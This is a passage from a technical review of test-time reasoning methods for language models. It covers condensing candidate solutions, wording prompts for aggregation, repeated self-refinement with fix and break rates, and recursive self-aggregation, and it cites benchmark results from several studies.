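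*ODSA* (2026) describes a more selective approach. In its system, one model manages the work and reads the candidates to decide what to investigate next, while another compares them. Both need to see where two attempts diverge and which intermediate result looks doubtful, so a bare answer is too little. Full derivations are too much, because they could overflow the prompt or draw the managing model into solving the problem again. For short-answer problems, an extra call therefore reduces each attempt to its final answer and a numbered list of steps, each with its result. Candidate 1 of the divisor problem might become:

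1. 9! = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7.
2. The divisor cannot contain 2 or 5.
3. The divisors left to check are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81.
4. Those ending in 1 are 1 and 81, so the answer is 82.

Here the missing 7 is easy to spot between the first and third steps. A shorter summary, such as "checks the remaining divisors", would hide the mistake. Programs go into the prompt in full because the code already shows the candidate's steps.

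### Condensing many attempts into one workspace

A summary can also cover a whole set of attempts. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) call their version *Parallel-Distill-Refine* in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*. In each round, a model writes several drafts in parallel, then condenses them into a short "workspace" with a fixed maximum length. The next round reads only the problem and this workspace. The last round writes a single solution. The workspace limit caps how much each call has to read, however many drafts the system generates, except for the call that condenses them.

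With 49,000 tokens along the path to the final answer, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 using the workspace and 76.9% in a single long attempt. That count approximates waiting time and excludes parallel drafts that are not on the path, so the workspace method used more tokens in total.

A workspace can be a written summary of agreements, contradictions, established facts and open questions, or simply a few of the drafts. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues compared four versions, with 16, 8 and 4 drafts in successive rounds. Where drafts had to compete for a place, the same model graded them. These are the results at the largest thinking budget:

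| What the next round reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2025 | o3-mini, AIME 2024 | o3-mini, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary of all drafts | 88.8% | 87.7% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| Two top drafts, chosen separately for each new attempt | 90.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 77.9% |
| The same two top drafts for every new attempt | 87.7% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| Two random drafts | 88.1% | 79.6% | 82.3% | 72.1% |

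The choice made little difference on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the summary beat random drafts by 8 points for Gemini and 11 for o3-mini. Some of this advantage may arise because the summary draws on every draft, while the other versions show only two. Each contest has just 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points means little.

To test how the correctness of the drafts in the workspace affects accuracy, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues used the answer key to choose the two drafts passed on after each round. When they passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply on both contests, and much further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute this difference to Gemini's better ability to check its own work. On AIME 2024, passing on only correct drafts, when there were any, raised accuracy above the level with random drafts.

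The test compares wrong drafts with random ones, many of which were right, so the fall reflects both the misleading effect of the wrong drafts and the loss of help from the right ones. Comparing against a fresh solve, with no drafts shown, would separate these effects. The workspaces also contained whole drafts, so the test does not show how much wrong material would have remained in a written summary.

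Results on four AIME 2024 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually missed give some idea of what condensing can and cannot do. The researchers ran a smaller version of the system, with 16 first-round drafts and four rounds in total, and a larger one, with 32 first-round drafts and five rounds.

| Question | Right among the 32 first drafts | Final answer right, smaller version | Final answer right, larger version |
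|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 of 16 runs | 10 of 16 runs |
| 2 | 0 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

On question 1, fewer than a tenth of the first drafts were right, but the larger system answered correctly in most runs. When no first draft was right, the system never answered correctly. Selecting a correct draft would produce this pattern, though four questions are too few to rule out that the system combined parts of several drafts.

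For question 2, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues suggest *summary drift*, in which a summary gives too much weight to a wrong idea and later rounds reinforce it. That could happen, but the evidence here is a difference of one run in 16. Question 3 is more informative for a builder, because it started with as many right drafts as question 1 and gained nothing from the extra computation. Either the summary dropped the right solution, which was outnumbered by 29 wrong ones, or it kept the solution and the model failed to use it. Reading the summaries would show whether the fix is a better summary or a model that makes better use of it.

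## Wording the instruction

After choosing and cleaning the candidates, the builder has to tell the model what to do with them. Researchers have mostly written these instructions by hand, without testing alternatives. Venkatraman and colleagues barely adjusted theirs, because they wanted results that a plain implementation could match. In the few experiments that change the wording and little else, some effects are negligible and others very large, and a sentence that helps one model can hurt another.

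### What the published prompts ask for

In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model solve a problem and then solve it again ten times, each time with its latest solution in the prompt. The table compares their instruction with those of four methods described earlier.

| Prompt | What the model learns about the candidates | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | "Any, all, or none" may be correct or complete | Review them, correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas |
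| Venkatraman and colleagues | Some may contain errors | Combine the useful ideas, choose the correct path where they disagree, and try a different strategy if all are wrong |
| Li, Feng and colleagues, for mathematics | They are "potential responses" | Consider their consistency, then write a correct solution |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nothing | Check each draft, give a verdict, then adopt a correct draft or write a new solution |
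| Wu and colleagues | It is "a previous attempt" | Solve the problem independently |

The differences matter most when a candidate is partly right. In the divisor problem, candidate 1 factorises 9! correctly but then omits the 7. Zhao and colleagues' wording encourages the model to fill that gap. Cheng and colleagues tell the model to stop checking a draft at its first fatal error. For candidate 1, the model would confirm the factorisation, reject the incomplete list of divisors and write its own solution. Candidate 2 has the wrong number of threes in the factorisation itself, so the model would stop before reaching the useful part, which keeps both 3 and 7.

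The request for a different strategy suits this example poorly, because all three wrong candidates had a workable strategy and made a slip in carrying it out. Venkatraman and colleagues use a better condition when there is only one candidate, asking for a new strategy only if that candidate is "entirely wrong". Both instructions depend on the model noticing that a candidate is wrong, which models often fail to do.

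Li, Feng and colleagues did not want the model to judge the candidates, but their prompts still involve some judgment. For mathematics, the researchers ask the model to consider whether the solutions are consistent, and for graduate-level science questions, whether they are consistent and correct. A model that looks for consistency may do something close to a vote, though the researchers did not test the prompt without the phrase about consistency.

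### Writing a new solution or choosing one

They did test a different change, in which the model read the same three candidates but either wrote a new solution or gave the number of the best one. The two mathematics prompts are otherwise nearly identical, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons of wording.

The test covered four models from 2024, two on six tasks with right and wrong answers, and the other two on three. Writing a new solution scored higher than choosing an existing one in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The average advantage was 1.4 points, and the largest was on general-knowledge questions, where GPT-4o mini scored 85.1% when it wrote a new answer and 80.5% when it chose one.

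The advantage may come more from solving the problem again than from combining the candidates. These models reason by writing out steps, and asking for a full solution gives them more room to do so. For programming tasks, the prompt required the chosen candidate's number before the explanation, so the model had to choose before it could reason. A reasoning model thinks before it answers under either instruction, so it might gain less from being asked for a full solution.

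Asking for a new solution does not always beat a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues gave their prompt to Qwen3-1.7B without special training and compared its answers with a majority vote over the same eight candidates. When the model read its own candidates, it scored below the vote on AIME 2024 (63.6% against 67.9%) and AIME 2025 (44.9% against 45.9%), and about a point above it on each of the two HMMT contests. With candidates from the larger Qwen3-8B, it again scored below the vote on both AIME contests and above it on both HMMT contests. After training with the same prompt, the model beat the vote in every case, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle.

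### Neutral or directed wording

A model told to find and fix mistakes in an earlier solution may also change correct answers, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiments on self-correction. Wu and colleagues therefore don't ask for corrections or hint at whether the previous attempt is right.

They compared this neutral wording with several alternatives, using Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode on the 63 problems of AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. With each wording, the model wrote one solution and then refined it ten times. The table gives the accuracy of the last answer, averaged over the two contests.

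| What the model read at each refinement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No refinement, a single attempt | 53.8% |
| Its full previous solution, neutral wording | 63.6% |
| Its full previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 60.4% |
| Only the final answer of its previous solution | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 50.6% |

The neutral wording scored 3.2 points higher than the directed one. Having a relevant solution to read had a larger effect, adding 6.6 points even with the directed wording. These gains are consistent with the losses that Cheng and colleagues measured, because their drafts were always wrong, whereas more than half of the first solutions here were right.

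The directed wording hurt results because it led the model to correct fewer wrong answers than the neutral wording did. Unexpectedly, it also led the model to spoil fewer right ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model is better able to correct earlier mistakes when it can choose how to use the solution. Another possible explanation is that a model asked to check a solution tends to approve it.

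The comparison can't show which words matter, because the neutral prompt both leaves out the request for corrections and adds a request to solve the problem independently. The added request could account for the whole difference, since a model that works through the problem again has another chance to get it right. Wu and colleagues do not include the directed prompt in their list of prompts, so a builder can't reproduce the comparison exactly.

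The model must have relied on the previous solution when refining, despite the instruction to work "independently". Its five attempts used 68.6% fewer tokens in total than ten separate samples. If the first attempt was of ordinary length, the refinements averaged only about half the length of a fresh solution.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues give no error margins for these figures. They describe each accuracy as an average over 12 runs per problem, but 27 of the 30 accuracies after refinement in their main results correspond to a whole number of problems, which would be unlikely for such averages. If the figures come from fewer runs, a gap of 3.2 points could amount to two problems out of 63.

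Showing only the previous answer was 4.3 points worse than showing the full solution with the same neutral approach, mainly because the model changed right answers to wrong ones about twice as often. Without the earlier working, it has nothing to check when its new answer disagrees with the old one. A model that first got 103 on the divisor problem and then skips 21 on its next attempt could find the omission by comparing the two lists, but not by comparing 103 with 82.

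Even so, giving the model only the bare answer scored 5.5 points higher than a single attempt. An answer that the model reaches again is more likely to be right, and a disagreement is a reason to recheck the work. But a single answer lacks the hint that a list of several candidates' answers provides when one of them is repeated.

### Asking for a check first

Cheng and colleagues tested what the check in their prompt contributes by removing it and changing nothing else. The large gain GPT-OSS-20B made on competition problems without the check, described earlier, is not typical.

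The full results, which cover six models and eight tasks, are much more mixed. The table shows how many percentage points the check added or subtracted when the prompt contained one wrong draft. The contest column averages AIME and HMMT for 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Contests | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux | CRUXEval-I | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −6.2 | −2.5 | +1.8 | −6.1 | −0.3 |
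| GPT-OSS-20B | −22.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | −0.3 | +10.0 | +8.0 | +1.1 | +5.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | +1.5 | +7.8 | +7.6 | −0.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +11.5 | +16.6 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.9 | +8.4 | +7.7 | +1.8 | +3.6 |

The check helped in 24 of the 48 combinations of model and task, counting the four contests separately. The model mattered more than the task. For the two GPT-OSS models, the check lowered accuracy in 14 of 16 cases. For the Nemotron and Qwen models, it made little difference on competition problems but helped in 15 of the 16 other cases, by 8 to 17 points on the two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux).

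Qwen3-32B had the largest gain. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, it scored 70.6% with no draft, 40.5% with a wrong draft and a check, and 23.9% with a wrong draft and no check. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so without the check the model was evidently following the draft on many questions. The prompt lets the model "adopt and polish" a correct draft. If nothing requires it to examine the draft first, it may accept any plausible-sounding explanation.

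Cheng and colleagues point out that a check also makes the response longer, which gives the model more text to keep track of. This might explain some of the harm to the GPT-OSS models, but not why the other models were mostly unharmed. With two wrong drafts in the prompt, the check again helped every model except GPT-OSS-20B on the two multiple-choice tests, though by at most 7.3 points.

All of these tests used wrong drafts, where a check can help most. If the draft is correct, a check can only confirm it or lead the model to reject a good solution. Cheng and colleagues do not report the same comparison for correct drafts, so a builder whose candidates are usually correct could see a smaller benefit than the table suggests, or none.

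### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

A stronger instruction is to tell the model outright that a draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues did this in several places, in capital letters. They still had the model go through the draft and let it reuse sound ideas, but told it not to copy the final answer.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, no label | Wrong draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
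| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.2% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.2% | 32.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Redux | 58.9% | 22.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |

The label usually helps. Adding it to a wrong draft raised accuracy in 39 of the 48 combinations and lowered it in seven. Five of those seven involve GPT-OSS-120B, which did worse with the label on all four contests. On AIME 2024, its correct answers fell from 70 to 40 in 160 attempts. That contest supplied only ten problems, but the model also lost between 8.5 and 21.2 points on each of the other three. Cheng and colleagues do not explain why true and useful information would lower accuracy.

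Even with the label, models did better with no draft than with a wrong one in 42 of the 48 combinations. Five of the six exceptions were on MMLU-Redux, where every model but GPT-OSS-20B scored higher with a labelled wrong draft. The sixth was a small gain for Qwen3-8B on HMMT 2024.

The likely reason is that the label removes one of four options. Suppose that, without a draft, a model picks the right option 65% of the time, the draft's wrong option 20% of the time and the other two options a combined 15% of the time. If the model avoids the draft's option and divides its answers among the rest in the same proportions, it will be right 65/80 of the time, or 81%. The gain is large when the model would often make the draft's mistake itself. That is likely here because the drafts came from three of the strongest models in the study, including Nemotron-32B.

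Ruling out one answer is much less useful in a contest such as AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and the model still has to find a derivation. GPQA Diamond also has four options, but none of the six models beat its unaided score there, though three came within 3 points. Cheng and colleagues note that MMLU-Redux depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. When a question requires a long argument, the draft's faulty steps may hurt more than ruling out an option helps.

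The draft may have contributed nothing to the gains on MMLU-Redux. Cheng and colleagues did not run a fairer comparison, which would give the model the question and tell it that one option is wrong, without showing it the draft.

In ordinary use, the builder doesn't know which candidates are wrong, so can't label them accurately. Labelling every candidate wrong as a precaution would tell the model to avoid the right answer whenever a candidate has it. Some errors can be detected, such as when a program fails its tests or a Game of 24 expression doesn't equal 24. Even then, deleting the candidate would usually have worked better than labelling it for the models in this study.

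### Permission to reuse, and longer instructions

Several prompts invite the model to reuse sound steps. When Cheng and colleagues removed this invitation in the Game of 24, new answers still resembled the wrong draft, so the invitation does not fully explain the resemblance.

The effect of removing it on accuracy is unknown, because the only result reported for this version is the resemblance. The change was mild, since the model could still adopt a draft that it judged correct. Nobody has tested an outright ban on reuse, which would give up the main reason for showing candidates.

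Longer instructions can cause their own problems. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two models to revise their reasoning as they wrote it and to mark each revision with special tags. The prompt contained no candidate solutions. The average score over ten tasks fell from 55.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.9% to 51.4% for Qwen3-8B.

They conclude that a prompt alone can't teach a model to revise well as it writes. The required format may have contributed to the poor results. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of commonsense questions fell from 62.8% to 30.3%, which could also happen if the scoring program failed to find answers among misplaced tags. A developer who asks for verdicts or other marked-up text should check how often the model follows the format before concluding that the idea doesn't work.

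### Which choices have evidence behind them

The best-supported choice is to ask the model for a complete new solution instead of the number of the best candidate. This produced a small gain across four models, all now old. Including the working also has some support, at least when the model refines its own attempt.

For a single previous attempt, neutral wording is a sensible default. The evidence for it comes from one small model and may depend on the request to solve the problem independently, but adopting it takes no extra effort. Neutral wording is riskier for a set of candidates, because if one of four is right, a model that really did solve the problem independently would lose the advantage of aggregating them. No published test has compared neutral and directed wording on several candidates.

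Whether to ask for a check depends on the model. Builders have good reason to include one when using a Qwen or Nemotron model for multiple-choice questions, and to leave it out when using GPT-OSS for competition mathematics. For any other model, the published results are too inconsistent to predict whether a check will help or hurt, so builders should test both prompts on correct and incorrect drafts.

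The remaining phrases are customary, and nobody has published a test that removes them one at a time, though they seem harmless. Many prompts warn that the candidates may contain mistakes. Some add that all of them may be wrong, or ask for a new strategy in that case. The warning that all may be wrong at least makes clear that the model doesn't have to choose one of the candidates. The request for a new strategy is harder to defend, because it can lead the model away from a sound method that needed only a small correction.

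## Refining again, or starting over

A developer with a working refinement prompt still has to decide how many times to run it. Another round may correct a wrong answer or introduce an error into a right one, and the same computation could go toward fresh attempts instead.

### When another round helps

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round, f the fix rate and b the break rate. After the round, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the model has just fixed:

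new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Accuracy rises only if fixes outnumber breaks, which means that f(1 − a) must exceed ba. If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves toward the balance point, where fixes and breaks cancel out:

f / (f + b)

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and this point by 1 − f − b. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the final accuracy, but it determines whether refinement is a gain or a loss. A model that starts at 50% improves if its fix rate is higher than its break rate, while one that starts at 80% needs a fix rate more than four times its break rate.

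Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the accuracy they measured over five rounds. If the break rate is zero, as in the early studies that stopped revising once the answer was correct, accuracy rises toward 100% as long as every problem has some chance of being fixed.

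It is safer to assume constant rates for one problem than for a whole benchmark. A benchmark's fix rate is an average over the problems that are still wrong, and the easily fixed ones leave that group first. The average should therefore fall from round to round even if no single problem's rate changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found the benchmark rates stable enough to treat as constants, but over only a few rounds.

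### A chain of eleven solutions

The neutral prompt that Wu and colleagues tested is part of a method they call *In-Context RSI* (recursive self-improvement). Each of the ten refinement prompts includes only the latest visible solution, without the hidden thinking behind it. Average accuracy over five contests rose from 34.8% to 39.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 55.8% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 60.1% to 66.3% for Qwen3-8B.

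Fix and break rates were also measured for each version of the prompt, using Qwen3-4B on the two 2026 contests. The table compares the accuracy after ten refinements with the accuracy the formula predicts from a starting point of 53.8%.

| What the model read at each refinement | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, neutral wording | 3.8% | 2.0% | 59.4% | 63.6% |
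| Full previous solution, told to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| Only the previous answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

With the neutral wording, the first refinement should fix about 1.8 wrong answers per hundred problems and spoil 1.1 correct ones. Fixed and spoiled answers would balance at an accuracy of about 66%, but at these rates ten rounds would cover less than half the distance to that level. The observed accuracy was about 4 points higher than predicted.

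Rates that differ between problems and change between rounds can produce such a gap. Suppose that 46 of 100 answers start out wrong and that the model never makes a right answer wrong. Twelve of the 46 each have a 30% chance of being fixed per round, and the other 34 are never fixed. The fix rate is then 7.8% in the first round and 0.4% in the tenth. After ten rounds, the model has fixed 11.7 answers on average. The average fix rate over twenty rounds is only 1.7%, because most of those rounds come after most of the fixable answers have been fixed. Using that average as a constant rate would give only 7.1 fixes after ten rounds.

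The example works only if the rates and the accuracy are measured over different rounds. If the rate comes from the same ten rounds as the accuracy, the formula predicts about 12 fixes, close to the true number. Wu and colleagues did take their rates from a separate batch of runs, and the two batches must have behaved differently. At the published rates, the first round adds 0.7 points and later rounds add less, so ten rounds could not add the 9.8 points they observed. Chance may also have contributed, since there were few problems.

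They point out that the balance points are within 2 percentage points of the observed accuracies. This supports the model less than it seems to, because with either full-solution prompt, accuracy should still have been well short of the balance point after ten rounds.

In the last row of the table, the model sees a solution to a different problem, which gives it nothing to build on, so each refinement is close to a fresh solve. In the first round, it would fix 6.7 wrong answers and break 7.4 right ones per hundred problems. Showing it an earlier solution to the same problem instead cuts the break rate to a seventh and the fix rate to about a quarter. The earlier attempt therefore improves accuracy mainly by preserving right answers, even though the model corrects fewer wrong ones.

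Wrong answers can therefore persist through many rounds of refinement. One problem asks for the expected length of the piece at the red end of a stick after five rounds of picking a piece at random and halving it. Qwen3-4B's tenth solution still gave 1/10. The eleventh used a new recurrence, based on the squared lengths of the pieces, and reached the right answer, 63/256. A vote over eleven independent solutions failed, with three votes for 1/10 and two for 63/256, but the refinement chain would also have failed if it had stopped at the tenth solution. In a geometry problem, the tenth solution corrected the coordinates but kept the old answer, which changed only in the eleventh.

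### A model that gets worse each round

By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy fell from round to round when Cheng and colleagues ran 16 chains in which the model repeatedly refined its latest solution, whether right or wrong. They call this decline *self-deterioration*. A majority vote over independent solutions, however, improved steadily.

The fix and break rates may explain this. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly 20.5% of the time when the prompt contained a wrong draft (the fix rate) and incorrectly 23.2% of the time when it contained a right one (the break rate). These rates give a balance point of 47%, well below the 58.6% that the model scored from scratch. The estimate is rough because other models wrote the drafts, but it shows that a high fix rate doesn't guarantee that refining will help. GPT-OSS-20B corrected wrong drafts far more often than Qwen3-4B did, though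 on different problems, but it also spoiled too many right ones.

The prompt's wording may explain part of the difference between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Without the request to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B's fix rate would be 42.3%. If its break rate stayed the same, the balance point would rise to 65%, and refinement would help. But Qwen3-4B gained accuracy even when told to check and correct its previous solution, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. Running both models with both prompts would show how much the wording and the model each matter.

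GPT-OSS-20B can still benefit from earlier attempts. When Venkatraman and colleagues tested it and four other models with several solutions in the prompt, its accuracy improved substantially.

### Refining a population

Their method, *recursive self-aggregation*, keeps a whole population of solutions:

1. The model writes N independent solutions.
2. For each new solution, the system draws K solutions at random from the population, and the model writes an improved one from them. It does this N times.
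3. The N new solutions replace the old population, and step 2 repeats for T rounds.
4. The system returns a random member of the last population. A majority vote would also work.

This is ordinary self-refinement when K and N are both 1. The standard setting was N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
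|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement, ten rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| One aggregation of four solutions | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Majority vote over 160 solutions | 68.3% | 35.0% | n/a | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Two correct programs rarely match exactly, so voting can't be used to choose among them. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, is the only test where voting did best.

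Voting is the fair comparison for mixing solutions because it used about the same number of model calls, while self-refinement used about a sixteenth as many. Venkatraman and colleagues did not include a vote over 16 separate refinement chains, which would show how much of the advantage over self-refinement comes from mixing solutions and how much from generating more of them.

Output length may also have played a part. Venkatraman and colleagues capped each response at 8,192 tokens, a limit chosen to avoid frequent truncation. In Farmanfarmaian's tests, however, the same model's fresh solutions averaged 8,310 tokens on sets with no correct candidate, so some attempts at the hardest problems probably ran out of room. Later rounds could continue from where those attempts stopped, which a vote cannot do.

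The biggest improvement came from raising K from 1 to 2, and on most tasks there was little more to gain beyond 3. A simple calculation shows why the second solution matters so much. Suppose that only one solution in the population is right, and that the model gives the right answer with probability q whenever that solution is in its prompt, and otherwise fails. Each of the N prompts includes it with probability K/N, so the expected number of right solutions in the next round is

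N × (K/N) × q = Kq

With K = 1, Kq can never exceed one, even if the model always preserves the right answer. Farmanfarmaian found a success rate of q = 0.67 with one right candidate among four, so with K = 4, Kq is 2.7. A right answer can then spread through the population, and the chance of losing it in the first round is only about 5% when N is 16.

The method apparently works mostly by spreading right answers through the population. On both mathematics contests, the share of problems with at least one right solution in the population (pass@N) stayed roughly level over the rounds, while the accuracy of individual solutions rose toward it. On LiveCodeBench, pass@N fell by 6 to 8%. The method could solve a problem that the whole first population missed, but it did not do so often enough to raise pass@N. In practice, pass@N for the first population is a good estimate of the highest accuracy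 the method can reach.

A larger population (N) raises this ceiling, but correct answers need more rounds to spread through it. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller N when there is time for only a few rounds and the prompt has no room for more solutions. However, raising N to 32 slightly lowered accuracy on AIME and a set of game puzzles, and accuracy on a set of pattern-recognition puzzles declined after five rounds.

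The method also worked for a much stronger model. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. This was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost.

### Getting stuck

Repeated refinement can stop producing anything new. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared refinement chains with the same number of independent solutions. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A majority vote over the independent solutions beat the chains on AIME 2025, and choosing the independent program that passed the most tests beat them on LiveCodeBench.

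They considered three explanations:

- *Voting itself gives independent solutions an advantage.* Voting over the solutions in each chain did not close the gap. Nor did a perfect selector, which counts a problem as solved if any solution is right.
- *Long prompts harm the model.* Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on LiveCodeBench almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2%.
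- *Chains explore too little.* Solutions within a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models thought less when they could see earlier solutions. With all previous solutions in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking eventually fell below 2,000 tokens on average.

The third explanation fits best. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used the same false shortcut, in nearly the same words, and both gave 147. Chains that showed only the latest solution did slightly better than those that showed the full history.

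Gu and colleagues found that including earlier solutions in the prompt improved the result when they generated a single new solution. When they generated several and selected among them, starting without earlier solutions worked better. An earlier attempt can therefore improve the next answer while making a group of answers less varied.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose chain overtook a ten-sample vote at its fifth solution and was still 2.1 points ahead when both used about the same number of tokens. Their prompt resembles the plain request to answer again that Gu and colleagues used, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference. The models and contests differed, and the chain's advantage is small. On AIME 2026, one of the same contests, a vote over 64 samples from Qwen3-4B scored 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for the chain. That is a difference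 of one problem, and the vote used several times as many tokens. Chains may be the better choice when only a few calls are possible.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, describe such repetition as an *attractor*, a group of similar answers that the process rarely leaves once it enters. They tested three methods with three models on three benchmarks and grouped the answers by a numerical measure of their meaning. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. Recursive self-aggregation had the highest rate, 61% to 89% depending on the model and benchmark.

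An attractor is useful if its answers are right. To find harmful ones, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same model and method on the same problem. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in attractors, one attractor held only wrong answers and the other did not, so at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong on problems the model could have solved. Since about three quarters of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the harmful ones could add nearly 6 points of accuracy if every escape led to the right answer.

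They tried to keep runs from getting stuck in attractors by choosing a model at random for each call, from GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. This lowered the share of runs that entered an attractor early by 21.2 points compared with GPT-OSS-120B alone. It also raised the share of problems solved at some point during the run, to 3.3 points above independent sampling from the same mixture.

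But the mixture also abandoned more right answers. With recursive self-aggregation, GPT-OSS-120B alone had the best final accuracy, but a mixture in which it made about five of every six calls solved the most problems at some point. Changing models makes both wrong and right answers more likely to be abandoned, much as the unrelated solution did for Qwen3-4B. An annealed version, which explores with the mixture early and then relies more on the strongest model, raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on games. None of these tests included frontier models.

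### When tests protect the right answers

Showing the model an earlier attempt helps mainly by preserving correct answers. For code with reliable tests, that benefit disappears, because the system can keep any program that passes and retry only the failures. The break rate is then zero, so only the fix rate matters.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* tested this setting by giving small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. Three of its four prompts included the failed program. The simplest of these added only a notice that the program was wrong, so it measured the effect of seeing the failed program without any useful feedback. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

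| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to explain the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the smallest model its failed program and the test output seems to help it by 12.2 points compared with no retries, but the same number of fresh attempts helps it more. Fresh attempts eventually solved 42% of the tasks this model failed at first, compared with 28% for attempts with the failed program shown.

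The likely cause is copying, since 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the prompt included the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% when it didn't. Including the test output made no measurable difference over the bare notice. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the problem, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect either.

The penalty was smaller for stronger models. A DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of tasks on its first attempt lost 13.8 points when its retries included the failed program and the bare notice, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.9. A stronger model's failed program is probably closer to a working one, so keeping most of it does less harm.

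Better feedback can also change the result. When Gu and colleagues gave models the errors from every test, including those normally hidden, refinement caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. With only the public tests, a refinement chain stopped as soon as its program passed them, even if the program would fail the hidden tests. Other chains kept repeating the same failure. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

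*Try Again, Don't Look Back* used the same tests to end the retries and to decide the final score, so passing them always counted as success. Real projects rarely have such complete tests, and with weaker ones a builder would accept some wrong programs under any of the four prompts. For a small model with good tests, though, fresh attempts are the better default. About half of the total gain came from the first two retries, and by the seventh there was almost nothing left to gain.

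## Training a model to use candidates selectively

A prompt can ask a model to keep what is right in the candidates and drop what is wrong, but the model may lack the skill to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues measured how well prompting alone works using what they call the *refinement gap*, the accuracy of aggregation (reading the candidates and writing a new solution) minus that of a majority vote over the same candidates. For Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, the gap was zero with four candidates, as both methods averaged 39.4% over five mathematics benchmarks.

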